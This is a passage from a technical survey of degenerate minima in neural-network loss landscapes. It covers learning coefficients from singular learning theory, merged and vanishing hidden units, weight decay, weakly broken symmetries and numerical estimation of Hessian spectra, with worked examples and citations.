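The value 5/4 lies between r/2 = 1 and d/2 = 2. Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) gives a general method, summarised by Lau and colleagues, for losses that do not separate in this way. The method changes variables until the loss is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, times a factor that is never zero. The change of variables also multiplies the volume element by a product u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)·…, and λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Here the substitution A = u²p, B = u²q turns A² + B² + u⁴ into u⁴·(p² + q² + 1) and multiplies the volume element by u⁴, so λ is again (4 + 1)/4 = 5/4.

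The size of the quartic term depends strongly on whether the other parameters readjust. Take w = 1, c = 2, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the three inputs x = 1, 2, 3. If only the input weights move, to 1 + u/2 and 1 − u/2, the loss is about 0.0154·u⁴. If A and B then take their best values, they cancel most of the change in the outputs, and the loss falls to about 0.00067·u⁴, a coefficient 23 times smaller.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analysed this geometry for networks with one hidden layer, any number of inputs and a bias on each unit. They prove that when the incoming parameters of two units coincide, the output has zero first derivative with respect to their difference, and a second derivative proportional to a₁a₂. Suppose each unit has n incoming parameters, counting the bias, and the output has no bias. For sufficiently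 varied data, an exact fit with two merged units then has one exactly flat direction and n quartic ones, and

λ = (n + 1)/2 + n/4.

The condition c ≠ 0 is necessary. If c = 0, the two units cancel each other for any common input weight. Moving w₁ and w₂ apart then changes the outputs at first order, both null directions are exactly flat, and λ = 1.

Merged ReLU units behave differently, because a ReLU has a kink where its input is zero. The functions ½·ReLU(x + t) + ½·ReLU(x − t) and ReLU(x) differ only for x between −t and t, where the difference is a triangle of height |t|/2. If the inputs are spread evenly with density 1, the mean squared difference is |t|³/6. The growth exponent is therefore 3, which is impossible at a minimum of an analytic loss, and the direction adds 1/3 to λ instead of 1/4. On a finite training set with no input at exactly x = 0, the loss does not change until a kink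 reaches the nearest data point.

### Vanishing units and products of low rank

A unit can also contribute nothing to the output. With a₁ = c, w₁ = w and a₂ = 0, the network computes the same function for any value of w₂. The table gives the reduced loss, up to constant factors, at several weight settings of the two-tanh network that compute this function.

| Second unit | r | Reduced loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
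| a₂ ≠ 0 (and a₁ ≠ 0), w₂ = w | 2 | u⁴ | 5/4 |
| a₂ = 0, w₂ = w | 2 | a₂²·u⁴ | 5/4 |
| a₂ = 0, w₂ = 0 | 2 | a₂²·w₂² | 3/2, with m = 2 |
| a₂ = 0, w₂ not 0, w or −w | 3 | zero | 3/2 |

At the point with a₂ = 0 and w₂ = w, the loss is exactly flat along both null coordinate axes, but in directions between them it grows as the sixth power of the distance from the point. At the point with a₂ = w₂ = 0, the network's output changes by about a₂w₂x, and the reduced loss is the function x²y² from the first section.

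Fukumizu and Amari report, from earlier work, that the Fisher information matrix of a one-hidden-layer tanh network is singular exactly where a unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its output weight is zero, its input weights are all zero, or its incoming parameters are equal or opposite to those of another unit. If such a network reproduces the true function and has no redundant units, the minimum is regular.

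Linear networks have a similar degeneracy when their weight matrices have lower rank than their shapes allow. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and W₁ and W₂ are both the matrix with a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. Their product W₂W₁ is the same matrix, which we take as the target. Three of the product's four entries change at first order in the weights. The lower right entry changes only by the product of the lower right entries of W₂ and W₁, so the reduced loss is again x²y². The network has 8 parameters, with r = 3, λ = 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 and m = 2. If W₂ is instead the identity and W₁ stays the same, the network computes the same function, but all four entries change at first order. Then r = 4, λ = 2 and m = 1, and every null direction is exactly flat.

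The loss can grow more slowly in deeper networks. For example, a chain of N linear units with target zero has loss (w₁·w₂·…·w_N)², which grows as the 2N-th power of distance from the origin along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = … = w_N.

Slow growth can outweigh exact flatness. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

(w₁ − 1)²·(w₁² + w₂²)⁴,

which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and also at the origin. Along the line, λ = 1/2. The origin is an isolated minimum with no exactly flat direction, but near it the loss is roughly the eighth power of the distance. The region with loss below ε is a disc of radius about ε^(1/8), and its area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. As ε shrinks, the low-loss region at the isolated point becomes larger than the one around the line. Counting flat directions would rank the two minima the wrong way round.

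### Merged units that do not fit the data exactly

The quartic depends on the exact fit, and most networks do not fit exactly. Suppose the best single unit c·tanh(wx) leaves errors e(x). Copy it into the two-unit network by setting w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ + a₂ = c. To leading order, moving the input weights apart changes the loss by

(a₁a₂/c)·mean(e(x)·x²·tanh″(wx))·u².

The mean is fixed, but a₁a₂ changes sign along the line of splits, so unless the mean is zero, part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points. Fukumizu and Amari prove the general version for networks with one output. With several inputs the mean becomes a matrix, and every point on the line is a saddle if that matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Where the points are local minima, the loss has positive curvature in u and is flat only along the line of splits. In the two-tanh network, λ =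 r/2 = 3/2 at these minima.

They checked this with a two-unit network of logistic functions fitted to 100 noisy points from a target that one unit could not match. The loss at each of a million random points near the merged solution was higher than at the solution itself. In another experiment, they started a network with two inputs and three tanh units close to a local minimum of this kind and trained it on one example at a time. The error stayed almost constant for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped abruptly when the incoming weights of two units separated. These updates move the weights randomly along the line of minima until they reach the part of the line made up of saddle points, where they can leave it.

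A vanished unit is even less stable when errors remain, because the loss near a₂ = w₂ = 0 contains the term 2a₂w₂·mean(e·x), which is negative for one choice of signs. Fukumizu and Amari prove that such critical points are saddles. So a minimum can have a quartic direction only if the smaller network already fits the data, or if its errors happen to be uncorrelated with the second-order change in the output.

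### Whether training reaches these points

Researchers have calculated learning coefficients for only a few small networks in which they could also watch training. The toy model of superposition is one of them. It is an autoencoder that stores more input features than it has hidden dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the version with six features and two hidden dimensions,

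f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

which has 12 weights and 6 biases. Each input has a single nonzero feature, of a size drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and this made it possible to derive the expected loss in closed form. Each feature corresponds to a column of W, which is an arrow in the plane. The critical points they found are regular polygons, with k of the arrows pointing to the corners and the other arrows of length zero.

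The hexagon has λ = 8.5 because rotating the plane is its only exactly flat direction, which leaves 17 of the 18 parameters. The pentagon has λ = 7. The network ignores the sixth feature there, so that feature's arrow and bias can also move freely, giving four flat dimensions in total. In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth bias is positive and must equal exactly 1/12, which fixes those three parameters again and gives λ = 8.5. In all three cases λ = r/2, and there is no quartic growth. The losses are 0.0482 for the hexagon, 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0618 for the variant.

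Chen and colleagues trained the model with stochastic gradient descent on 1000 examples, using 30 random seeds and starting close to a square. They also ran 400 trajectories starting from samples of a Bayesian posterior. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the loss at known critical points, and the estimated λ rose in each transition between plateaus. Some runs went from a variant of the square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias, while others stopped at a variant of the square.

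So training did linger at very degenerate points, and some runs ended there, but the squares are hard to classify. In a square, neighbouring arrows are perpendicular and the active biases are zero. If the biases stay at zero, the inner product of two neighbouring arrows adds its square to the loss when it is positive and nothing when it is negative. The loss therefore has no second derivative at the square, so its growth exponent may not be even. Chen and colleagues have only estimates of λ for the squares, and for the most degenerate ones their estimator gave negative values, which are impossible for λ. They regard only the ordering as reliable in those cases. They also started runs near a square so that training would pass through high-loss critical points.

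No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the Bayesian posterior shifted from one to the other between 600 and 700 examples. At least in this model, training can stop at a solution with a smaller λ than the one where the posterior is concentrated.

For smooth units there is a simple reason why training gets close to a quartic minimum without arriving. In the example with a₁ = a₂ = 1, the loss along the valley is k·u⁴ with k ≈ 0.00067, and gradient descent with small steps follows du/dτ = −8k·u³, where τ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The solution approaches

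u ≈ 1/√(16kτ).

Reaching u = 0.1 takes τ ≈ 9,300, and reaching u = 0.01 takes a hundred times longer. In a quadratic direction, each tenfold reduction in u would take the same time. If training stops at u = 0.1, the curvature in u is 12k·u² ≈ 8·10⁻⁵, and at u = 0.01 it is 8·10⁻⁷. The Hessian at the endpoint therefore has a small positive eigenvalue in this direction, where the Hessian at the minimum has a zero eigenvalue. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, analyse the slow learning near such a region when the network that generated the data lies on it.

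Noise in the data also moves the minimum. Suppose the true function is c·tanh(wx) and the n targets contain random errors. The mean that multiplies u² is then a random number of size about 1/√n that can have either sign. If the output weights have the same sign, the merged point is a local minimum with curvature of order 1/√n for about half of all training sets. For the other half it is a saddle, and the loss is lower at u of order n^(−1/4), which for n = 10,000 is 0.1 times a constant that depends on the problem. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) point out the related result that the maximum likelihood estimator in such models does not become Gaussian even with unlimited data.

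Weight decay adds the penalty β·(sum of squared weights) to the loss. When β is small, the best solution lies close to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-tanh network, the sum of squares is c²/2 + 2w² if the units are merged with an equal split and c² + w² if the second unit has vanished. Weight decay therefore favours merging the units if c² > 2w² and a vanished unit if c² < 2w². In both cases it pushes the weights towards a singular point of the original loss.

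It then removes the singularity. In the example with c = 2 and w = 1, merging is cheaper (a sum of 4 against 5). To leading order the loss now grows along the valley as

0.71·β·u² + 0.00067·u⁴.

The quadratic term comes partly from the penalty and partly from the small errors that the penalty causes in the fit. With β = 10⁻⁴, it is larger than the quartic term up to u ≈ 0.3. The split direction is no longer exactly flat, and its curvature is also proportional to β. The penalty has therefore turned a minimum with one flat and one quartic direction into a regular minimum with two small curvatures.

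Linear networks show the same pattern with a sharper boundary. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study deep linear networks with weight decay and find that stronger decay favours solutions of lower rank. As β increases, the most accurate solutions become unstable one after another, at values of β that depend on the data. The simplest case has two weights and the loss (ab − s)² + β(a² + b²) with s > 0. If β < s, the minima have ab = s − β. If β > s, both weights are zero, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 2(β − s) and 2(β + s). At β = s exactly, the loss is

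s² + s·(a − b)² + a²b²,

which is quartic along a = b, with λ = 3/4. Ladewig and colleagues describe the critical slowing down that accompanies such transitions in networks with one hidden layer. With more hidden layers the transitions are abrupt, and the origin keeps a curvature of 2β in every direction, because the data then affect the loss only at third order or higher. In the two-weight network a β that misses s by 0.1% leaves a curvature of 0.002·s, and a quartic minimum requires a coincidence between a training setting and the data.

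## Small but positive curvature: weakly broken symmetries and insensitive directions

In the weight-decay example with β = 10⁻⁴, the loss along the valley is about 7·10⁻⁵·u² + 7·10⁻⁴·u⁴. This is a small-curvature direction, with an eigenvalue h of only about 1.4·10⁻⁴. Because the minimum along it is quadratic, it still contributes 1/2 to λ, as much as a direction with h = 100 would.

A direction with small positive curvature can look quartic or exactly flat at a coarse resolution, as the first section showed. A large network could have hundreds of thousands of such directions. They can arise because the network almost has a symmetry, or because changing some combinations of weights hardly affects its outputs on the data.

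### From a linear network to a ReLU network

Kühn and Rosenow start from the exact symmetries of linear networks and ask what happens to their zero eigenvalues when the network gradually becomes nonlinear. They use the Leaky ReLU

g(z) = z for z > 0 and (1 − ε)·z for z < 0.

At ε = 0 the network is linear, and at ε = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU network. The targets come from a network with the same weights, so the fit is exact and the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature in any direction is the mean square of the rate at which the outputs change along that direction.

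Two hidden units are enough to show the effect. Let

f(x) = a₁·g(z₁) + a₂·g(z₂), with z₁ = w₁·x and z₂ = w₂·x.

In the linear network, we can add α times w₂ to w₁ and subtract α·a₁ from a₂ without changing the output. This mixes the second unit into the first. With the Leaky ReLU, the output changes at the rate

a₁·z₂·(slope at z₁ − slope at z₂).

The slopes are equal when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and differ by ε otherwise. The curvature along the mixing direction is therefore ε²·a₁² times the mean of z₂² over all inputs, with z₂² replaced by zero where the signs agree. The curvature is proportional to ε² because the output change is proportional to ε and the loss squares that change.

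Rescaling a unit amounts to mixing it with itself. The signs then always agree, so the curvature stays zero for every ε, as the exact rescaling symmetry of Leaky ReLU units requires.

In a numerical example, the network has two independent standard normal inputs and six parameters, set to w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and a₁ = a₂ = 1.

| ε | Eigenvalues that are positive in the linear network | Other eigenvalues |
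|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.71, 2.71 | 0.0055, 0.0012, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1.47, 0.90 | 0.51, 0.12, 0, 0 |

Two of the zeros in the last column remain zero, and these are the rescalings. The other two become 0.55·ε² and 0.12·ε² to leading order, which predicts 0.55 and 0.12 for the ReLU network, close to the exact values. But the ReLU is not a small perturbation of a linear unit, and in a network this small the gap between the two groups nearly closes, since 0.51 isn't much smaller than 0.90.

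The outputs of the linear network do not change along its symmetry directions. The outputs of the Leaky ReLU network differ from them by terms of order ε, so they change along these directions at a rate of order ε, and the curvature is therefore of order ε². By the min-max principle for symmetric matrices, if the curvature is at most κ in every direction of an m-dimensional subspace, then at least m eigenvalues are at most κ. So there are at least as many eigenvalues of order ε² as the linear network has symmetry directions. Kühn and Rosenow show that this holds for fully connected networks of any depth, any input distribution, and any activation function that can be written as a small departure from a linear one.

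In a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, they can say more. The Leaky ReLU equals (1 − ε/2)·z + (ε/2)·|z|. Replacing x by −x reverses the sign of the linear part's output derivatives and leaves those of the absolute-value part unchanged, so the products of the two average to zero. Hence

H(ε) = (1 − ε/2)²·H_lin + (ε/2)²·H_abs,

where H_lin is the Hessian of the linear network and H_abs is the corresponding matrix for a network with |z| as its activation. An eigenvalue that starts at zero then grows as

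h(ε) = (ε²/4)·μ − (ε⁴/16)·q + …,

where μ is an eigenvalue of H_abs restricted to the symmetry subspace, the space spanned by the linear network's symmetry generators. The number q is never negative, and it is zero only if the eigenvector stays inside this subspace as ε grows. An eigenvalue that follows ε² all the way to ε = 1 is therefore evidence that its eigenvector is still a symmetry direction of the linear network.

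The learning coefficient λ changes abruptly when ε becomes positive. The linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs has 60 positive eigenvalues and λ = 30. If the nonlinearity lifts every symmetry direction except the 20 rescalings, then 440 eigenvalues are positive and λ = 220 for any ε > 0. But at ε = 10⁻⁴, 380 of these eigenvalues are of order 10⁻⁸, and a measurement with a much coarser resolution would still give a value near 30.

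### Where the eigenvectors point

Kühn and Rosenow tested the account on that network, using a single random draw of weights. Nearly all of the 380 lifted eigenvalues scaled as ε² up to the ReLU point, and the 20 rescaling eigenvalues stayed at zero. Three eigenvalues departed from this scaling near ε = 0.5 and joined the large ones, for a separate reason. ReLU units have positive average outputs, so the derivatives of the network's outputs have a nonzero mean over the inputs, and this mean adds one large eigenvalue for each of the three outputs.

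They also measured, for each unit eigenvector of the ReLU Hessian, the squared length of its projection onto the symmetry subspace. This overlap is 1 for an eigenvector inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. An overlap near 1 is weak evidence of alignment, because the subspace has 400 of the 460 dimensions and a random unit vector has an average overlap of 0.87. A low overlap is much more informative. The leading eigenvectors had overlaps near 0, and the bulk had overlaps near 1.

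A second hidden layer weakens the pattern. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the leading eigenvectors kept overlaps of about 0.2, and most eigenvalues stopped scaling as ε² before the ReLU point. The smallest positive eigenvalues appeared to follow higher powers of ε. That would happen if the outputs changed along some symmetry directions only at order ε², which would give curvature of order ε⁴.

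A convolutional example tests the idea where the symmetry subspace is small. The network applies an 11-weight filter along a one-dimensional input and combines the 190 results with 190 output weights. If the input wraps around at the ends, the network has 11 continuous symmetries. Without wrapping, only the rescaling between the layers remains, but the 11 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues had overlaps near 1 with the 11 symmetry directions of the wrapped network. A random vector would have an overlap of 0.055. This is stronger evidence than a high overlap with a subspace that fills most of the space, but the network is linear, so the result does not cover ReLU units.

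Kühn and Rosenow trained the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which has 410,880 weights, for 30 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. It reached 53% test accuracy, which is normal for a plain fully connected network on this task. Before training, they whitened the inputs by scaling the 100 input directions with the most variance, which together account for 90% of the total, to equal variance. The remaining directions kept a much smaller variance.

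For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without the ReLUs. This linear network has 100 effective input directions and nine effective outputs, so it has 900 directions of high curvature. The paper calls the space spanned by the other 409,980 directions the symmetry subspace, although 26,748 of them come from the low-variance inputs. A random vector's overlap with this subspace is about 0.998, with a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁴.

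Apart from nine outliers, the ReLU network's 900 leading Hessian eigenvectors had overlaps near zero, while the later eigenvectors had overlaps near 1. We can therefore predict quite accurately which directions have high curvature by removing the ReLUs from a trained network.

Computing all the eigenvectors was infeasible, because storing the Hessian alone would take more than a terabyte. Kühn and Rosenow computed the 5,000 with the largest eigenvalues and used a quantity they call coverage for the rest. The amounts by which the eigenvectors' overlaps fall short of 1 add up to exactly 900. The first 5,000 eigenvectors accounted for 95% of this total, so the remaining 405,880 have a combined shortfall of about 45, an average of 0.00011 each, compared with 0.0022 for a random vector.

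That argument places the tail inside the comparison subspace but doesn't determine the eigenvalues there. The coverage would be the same if a tail eigenvector had an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹² or exactly zero, or if the loss grew as the fourth power along it. Some tail eigenvalues could be negative, because training did not end at an exact critical point. The high overlap in the tail also follows from the result for the leading eigenvectors. Once 5,000 eigenvectors cover 95% of a 900-dimensional space, the others must lie almost entirely outside it.

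The experiment supports the account of where the curvature is large, but only indirectly supports the claim that the remaining directions are weakly broken symmetries. Following the eigenvalues as ε goes from 1 to 0 would test that claim more directly, but Kühn and Rosenow did this only for the small networks with known targets. Only the 256 rescalings and the 128 softmax shifts in the tail must be null directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix whatever the data.

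### Perturbing a symmetric reference

Arjevani also explains the spectrum by comparison with a nearby, more symmetric case, but keeps the ReLUs. The reference comes from changing something else: removing some biases, adjusting the data distribution, or measuring lengths in parameter space differently. What matters is whether the Hessian itself is symmetric, in the sense that

gᵀHg = H

for some linear transformation g of the parameter changes. If g also preserves lengths, it turns an eigenvector into another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A large group of such transformations therefore forces many eigenvalues to coincide.

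In the toy problem with two Gaussian clouds, for example, swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. At the minima Arjevani studies, changing the first-layer weights has the same effect on the output as swapping the two columns of that change and also swapping the input coordinates. The Hessian therefore has the same curvature along a first-layer change and its column-swapped version, even though generally no rescaling or permutation of hidden units other than the identity leaves the weights unchanged.

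Without biases in the last layer, the network has 16 parameters, 10 zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal positive eigenvalues. Restoring the two biases adds two zero eigenvalues, leaves the original 10 at zero and splits two of the pairs. In this example, breaking the symmetry therefore separates large eigenvalues from each other without creating small ones.

Small positive eigenvalues appear in a larger version with k clouds, k inputs and 2k units in each hidden layer. The reference case replaces the randomly placed cloud centres with the nearest set of perpendicular ones. The symmetry then identifies subspaces of directions "weakly aligned with the data", whose total dimension is proportional to k². The eigenvalues in these subspaces are small in the reference case, and standard perturbation bounds extend these estimates to the original centres. Only 2k − 1 directions in the 8k²-dimensional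 weight space have eigenvalues bounded away from zero.

A bulk of this kind can exist before training. Arjevani shows that the Hessian averaged over random initial weights has a positive eigenvalue of order at most 1/h, repeated at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the hidden width. This implies that, when h is large, almost all eigenvalues of the Hessian for a single random draw are near zero. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, had already found the same pattern in the Fisher information matrix of very wide random networks, where most eigenvalues are close to zero and the largest is huge.

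In both accounts, the near-zero bulk can be understood by perturbing a more symmetric case, and a shortage of data is not the main explanation, but they differ on the symmetry. Kühn and Rosenow use weight transformations that leave a linear network's function unchanged, which force eigenvalues to be zero until the ReLUs lift them. Arjevani's transformations leave the Hessian unchanged and force eigenvalues to be equal, whatever their size. According to Arjevani, the exact weight symmetries of the ReLU network usually explain only a vanishing fraction of the Hessian's null space. This does not contradict Kühn and Rosenow, whose symmetries are exact only in the linear network.

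They do differ on how many of the near-zero eigenvalues are exactly zero. Kühn and Rosenow find that most are small and positive, while at Arjevani's minima of the regression task about half the spectrum is exactly zero. The two-unit calculation above accounts for both results. The curvature of a mixing direction depends on the inputs for which one unit is on and the other is off. In Arjevani's region of positive second-layer weights, no such inputs exist for that layer, so mixing its units is exactly flat. With random weights and normally distributed inputs, typically about half the inputs turn on only one of the two units, so the direction has positive curvature. A trained network could contain both cases and intermediate ones, and counting how often only one unit of a pair is on would take little compute.

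Arjevani proves exact results for explicit minima of small networks and simplified versions of larger networks. Kühn and Rosenow have a less complete theory, but they test it on a network trained on real images.

### Weight decay, low-variance inputs and confident outputs

Weight decay lifts exact symmetries as well. Suppose training minimizes L(w) + β·|w|² and reaches a stationary point, so that ∇L = −2βw. For a rescaling generator g, the identity H·g = −(∂g)ᵀ∇L from the section on exact flat directions becomes

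H·g = 2β·g.

The Hessian of the unpenalized loss therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 2β along every rescaling direction, and the penalty's curvature raises this to 4β for the penalized loss. In the two-weight network with weight decay from the previous section, with s = 1, the curvature of (ab − 1)² along (1, −1) is 2β at the minimum. Kühn and Rosenow trained with β = 10⁻⁴ and left the penalty out of the Hessian they report. If their training had converged fully, the 256 rescaling directions would have had eigenvalues of 2·10⁻⁴ in that Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix would still have had eigenvalues of exactly zero along these directions.

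Small curvature also arises from input directions in which the data vary little. In linear regression with half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the input correlation matrix, the average of xxᵀ. If the inputs have a mean square of 10⁻⁶ along one of its eigenvectors, the curvature in that direction is h = 10⁻⁶. The minimum is still regular, and λ = d/2. A pixel that is black in every training image gives an exactly flat direction instead, but adding an image in which the pixel is not black would make the curvature positive.

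Real data have many directions of this kind. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, computed the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix for CIFAR-10 pixels, text passed through a language model, and recordings of birds. In all three cases the eigenvalues covered a very large range and were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

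Kühn and Rosenow compared whitened and original inputs in a trained network. Coverage by the first 5,000 eigenvectors was 95% with whitened inputs and 88% with the original ones. With the original inputs, the eigenvalues showed no break at the 900th. The leading eigenvectors still overlapped less with the comparison subspace than random vectors would, but the overlap rose gradually, without a jump. On ordinary data, then, low input variance and weakly broken symmetry act on the same directions, and the eigenvalues alone do not separate them.

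Very confident classifiers have small curvature for a third reason, which Kühn and Rosenow mention only briefly. With a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, the matrix B in the Gauss-Newton formula depends on the predicted probabilities. For two classes, each example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. If the correct class has a softmax input larger than the other's by m, p(1 − p) is about e^(−m) for large m, which is 4.5·10⁻⁵ at m = 10 and 2·10⁻⁹ at m = 20.

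Confidence therefore shrinks each example's contribution to the curvature in all directions, by an amount that differs between examples. Suppose a ten-class network makes uncertain predictions on 500 of its 50,000 training images and very confident predictions on the rest. The 500 images can produce at most 4,500 directions of sizeable curvature, since each contributes a term of rank at most nine. Any further curvature has to come from the confident examples, so it is small.

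The loss may also have no minimum. If a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the cross-entropy indefinitely. The loss for one example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope and curvature in m both shrink roughly as e^(−m). A tiny Hessian eigenvalue that arises this way isn't evidence of a flat, quartic or small-curvature direction, because all three are defined only at a minimum. Weight decay restores a minimum, but stopping training early doesn't.

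### Spectra without a gap

Scientists had seen similar spectra before deep learning, in many-parameter models of physical systems. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) calls a model sloppy if its Fisher information eigenvalues are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. Researchers first described this in models of biochemical reaction networks, and later in particle accelerator design, insect flight and other fields. Fitting such a model determines a few combinations of parameters very precisely and leaves others uncertain by orders of magnitude.

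A sloppy model may still have a regular minimum. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) calls a model sloppy if the smallest eigenvalue is at most about a thousandth of the largest. This is a statement about a ratio, and it is compatible with every eigenvalue being positive. Fitting a polynomial

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + w₄x⁴

to inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 shows this with no approximation. With half the mean squared error, the Hessian entry for wᵢ and wⱼ is the average of x^(i+j), which is 1/(i + j + 1). The five eigenvalues are about 1.57, 0.21, 0.011, 3.1·10⁻⁴ and 3.3·10⁻⁶. The loss is exactly quadratic, only one set of weights minimizes it, and λ = 5/2. With ten coefficients instead of five, the smallest eigenvalue is about 10⁻¹³ and λ = 5.

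Powers of x resemble one another on this interval, so a change in one coefficient can nearly cancel a change in the others. Mao and colleagues generalize this argument. If a function's Taylor series converges out to a distance R > 1, its k-th coefficient is at most a constant times R^(−k). A smooth model's predictions can therefore vary much less in some ways than in others, however many parameters it has.

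They argue that this cannot be the cause in deep networks, which can fit even random labels, and point to the data instead. In earlier experiments, networks with between 0.6 and 50 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures and optimizers, passed through similar sequences of predictions. Fifty dimensions were enough to reproduce 98% of the structure of the distances between these predictions. Linear models trained on the same images follow similar paths, and for these models Mao and colleagues derive the low dimension from the decay of the input eigenvalues. This evidence concerns predictions during training. For the Hessian at the end of training, they cite other work, which found that its spectrum resembles that of the input correlation matrix.

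Sloppiness also occurs outside data fitting. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) study systems that perform a task nearly as well as possible, such as an array of light receptors in an eye. They compared 1,141 receptors on a regular lattice with the same number placed at random, and the lattice always captured slightly more information. They write that "soft modes appear in addition to any true redundancies", and that these modes come partly from the problem, not just from the mechanism that solves it. Their five examples include a deep network that classifies images.

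Curvature can also look small only because other curvature is much larger. Arjevani analyses a simplified AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with one channel per layer, no biases and random d×d inputs. The analysis removes the exactly flat directions and uses a convenient choice of lengths in parameter space. As d grows, d² − 1 of the remaining eigenvalues stay of order 1, eight grow as d² and one grows as d⁴. For 32×32 inputs, most of the order-1 eigenvalues equal 0.68, while the largest eigenvalue is at least 335,000. On a plot showing the whole range, 0.68 would look like part of the cluster of eigenvalues at zero.

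When eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a log scale, there is no natural cutoff between small and zero. Mao and colleagues model their data with eigenvalues exp(−(i − 1)c) for i = 1, …, n, and assume more weights than examples. With n = 1,000 and c = 0.1, a linear model has 1,000 positive Hessian eigenvalues, the smallest about 4·10⁻⁴⁴, and each additional weight adds an exactly flat direction. Gradient descent with step size 0.5 multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h by 1 − 0.5·h at each step. After 100,000 steps, it has reduced the error by a factor of e or more in only about 110 of the 1,000 directions. In the others, the weights are still close to their starting values and the training loss still has a slope.

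The learning coefficient is just as hard to measure. If every weight combination can move by at most about 1, a direction affects the volume V(ε) only when h exceeds about 2ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, about 130 directions meet this condition, so the slope λ(ε) is near 66. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 23 directions and raises the slope by about 11.5. The slope levels off at the true value, λ = 500, only when ε falls below about 10⁻⁴⁴.

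## Deciding which eigenvalues are zero

A computed eigenvalue is almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide whether a value such as 10⁻⁹ or −3·10⁻⁸ represents a true zero. The possible error depends on the algorithm, the arithmetic, the amount of data and how close training came to a minimum.

### Computing the spectrum

The direct method is to build the whole Hessian and diagonalise it, which gives all d eigenvalues but takes memory that grows as d² and time that grows as d³. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, did this in 10 seconds for a recurrent network with 4,611 parameters, trained to remember three binary signals. For their vision transformer, with 22 million parameters, the matrix alone would fill 1.9 petabytes. Singh and colleagues shrank their images to 64 inputs so they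 could diagonalise full Hessians in double precision.

Methods for larger networks only multiply the Hessian H by vectors, which doesn't require storing H. To compute Hv for a vector v, one differentiates the loss, takes the inner product of the gradient with v, and differentiates again. This takes about as much compute as evaluating the gradient.

The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random unit vector q and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian H. After j steps it has j mutually perpendicular vectors, and projecting H onto the space they span gives a small j×j matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H, mainly the largest in magnitude according to *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023). In exact arithmetic, all the zero eigenvalues together produce at most one Ritz value.

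The number of zero eigenvalues has to be estimated from the weight of the Ritz value near zero, which is on average the fraction of eigenvalues near zero. If 990,000 out of a million eigenvalues are zero, one random starting vector q gives a weight of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.00014, or about 140 eigenvalues. But the weight would be practically the same if those 990,000 eigenvalues were all 10⁻⁹.

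*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) turns the Ritz values and weights into a smooth density. For a network with 15,910 parameters and a known spectrum, 80 quadrature nodes reproduced the smoothed density to about 10⁻¹⁴. The paper's large-scale experiments smooth with a Gaussian of variance 10⁻⁵ (standard deviation about 0.003), so an eigenvalue of 0.001 falls in the same peak as the zeros.

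Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality, so the algorithm returns copies of eigenvalues it has already found. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) saw several of these "ghosts" within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and used about ten steps for the largest models. With so few steps, the cluster of eigenvalues at zero can split between two Ritz values. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) therefore adds the weights of the two Ritz values closest to zero to estimate the Hessian's degeneracy.

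*Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains how to find the smallest eigenvalue of H by subtracting the largest eigenvalue from each diagonal entry of H before running power iteration, which makes the smallest eigenvalue the largest in magnitude. If H has negative eigenvalues, this finds the most negative one, not the one closest to zero.

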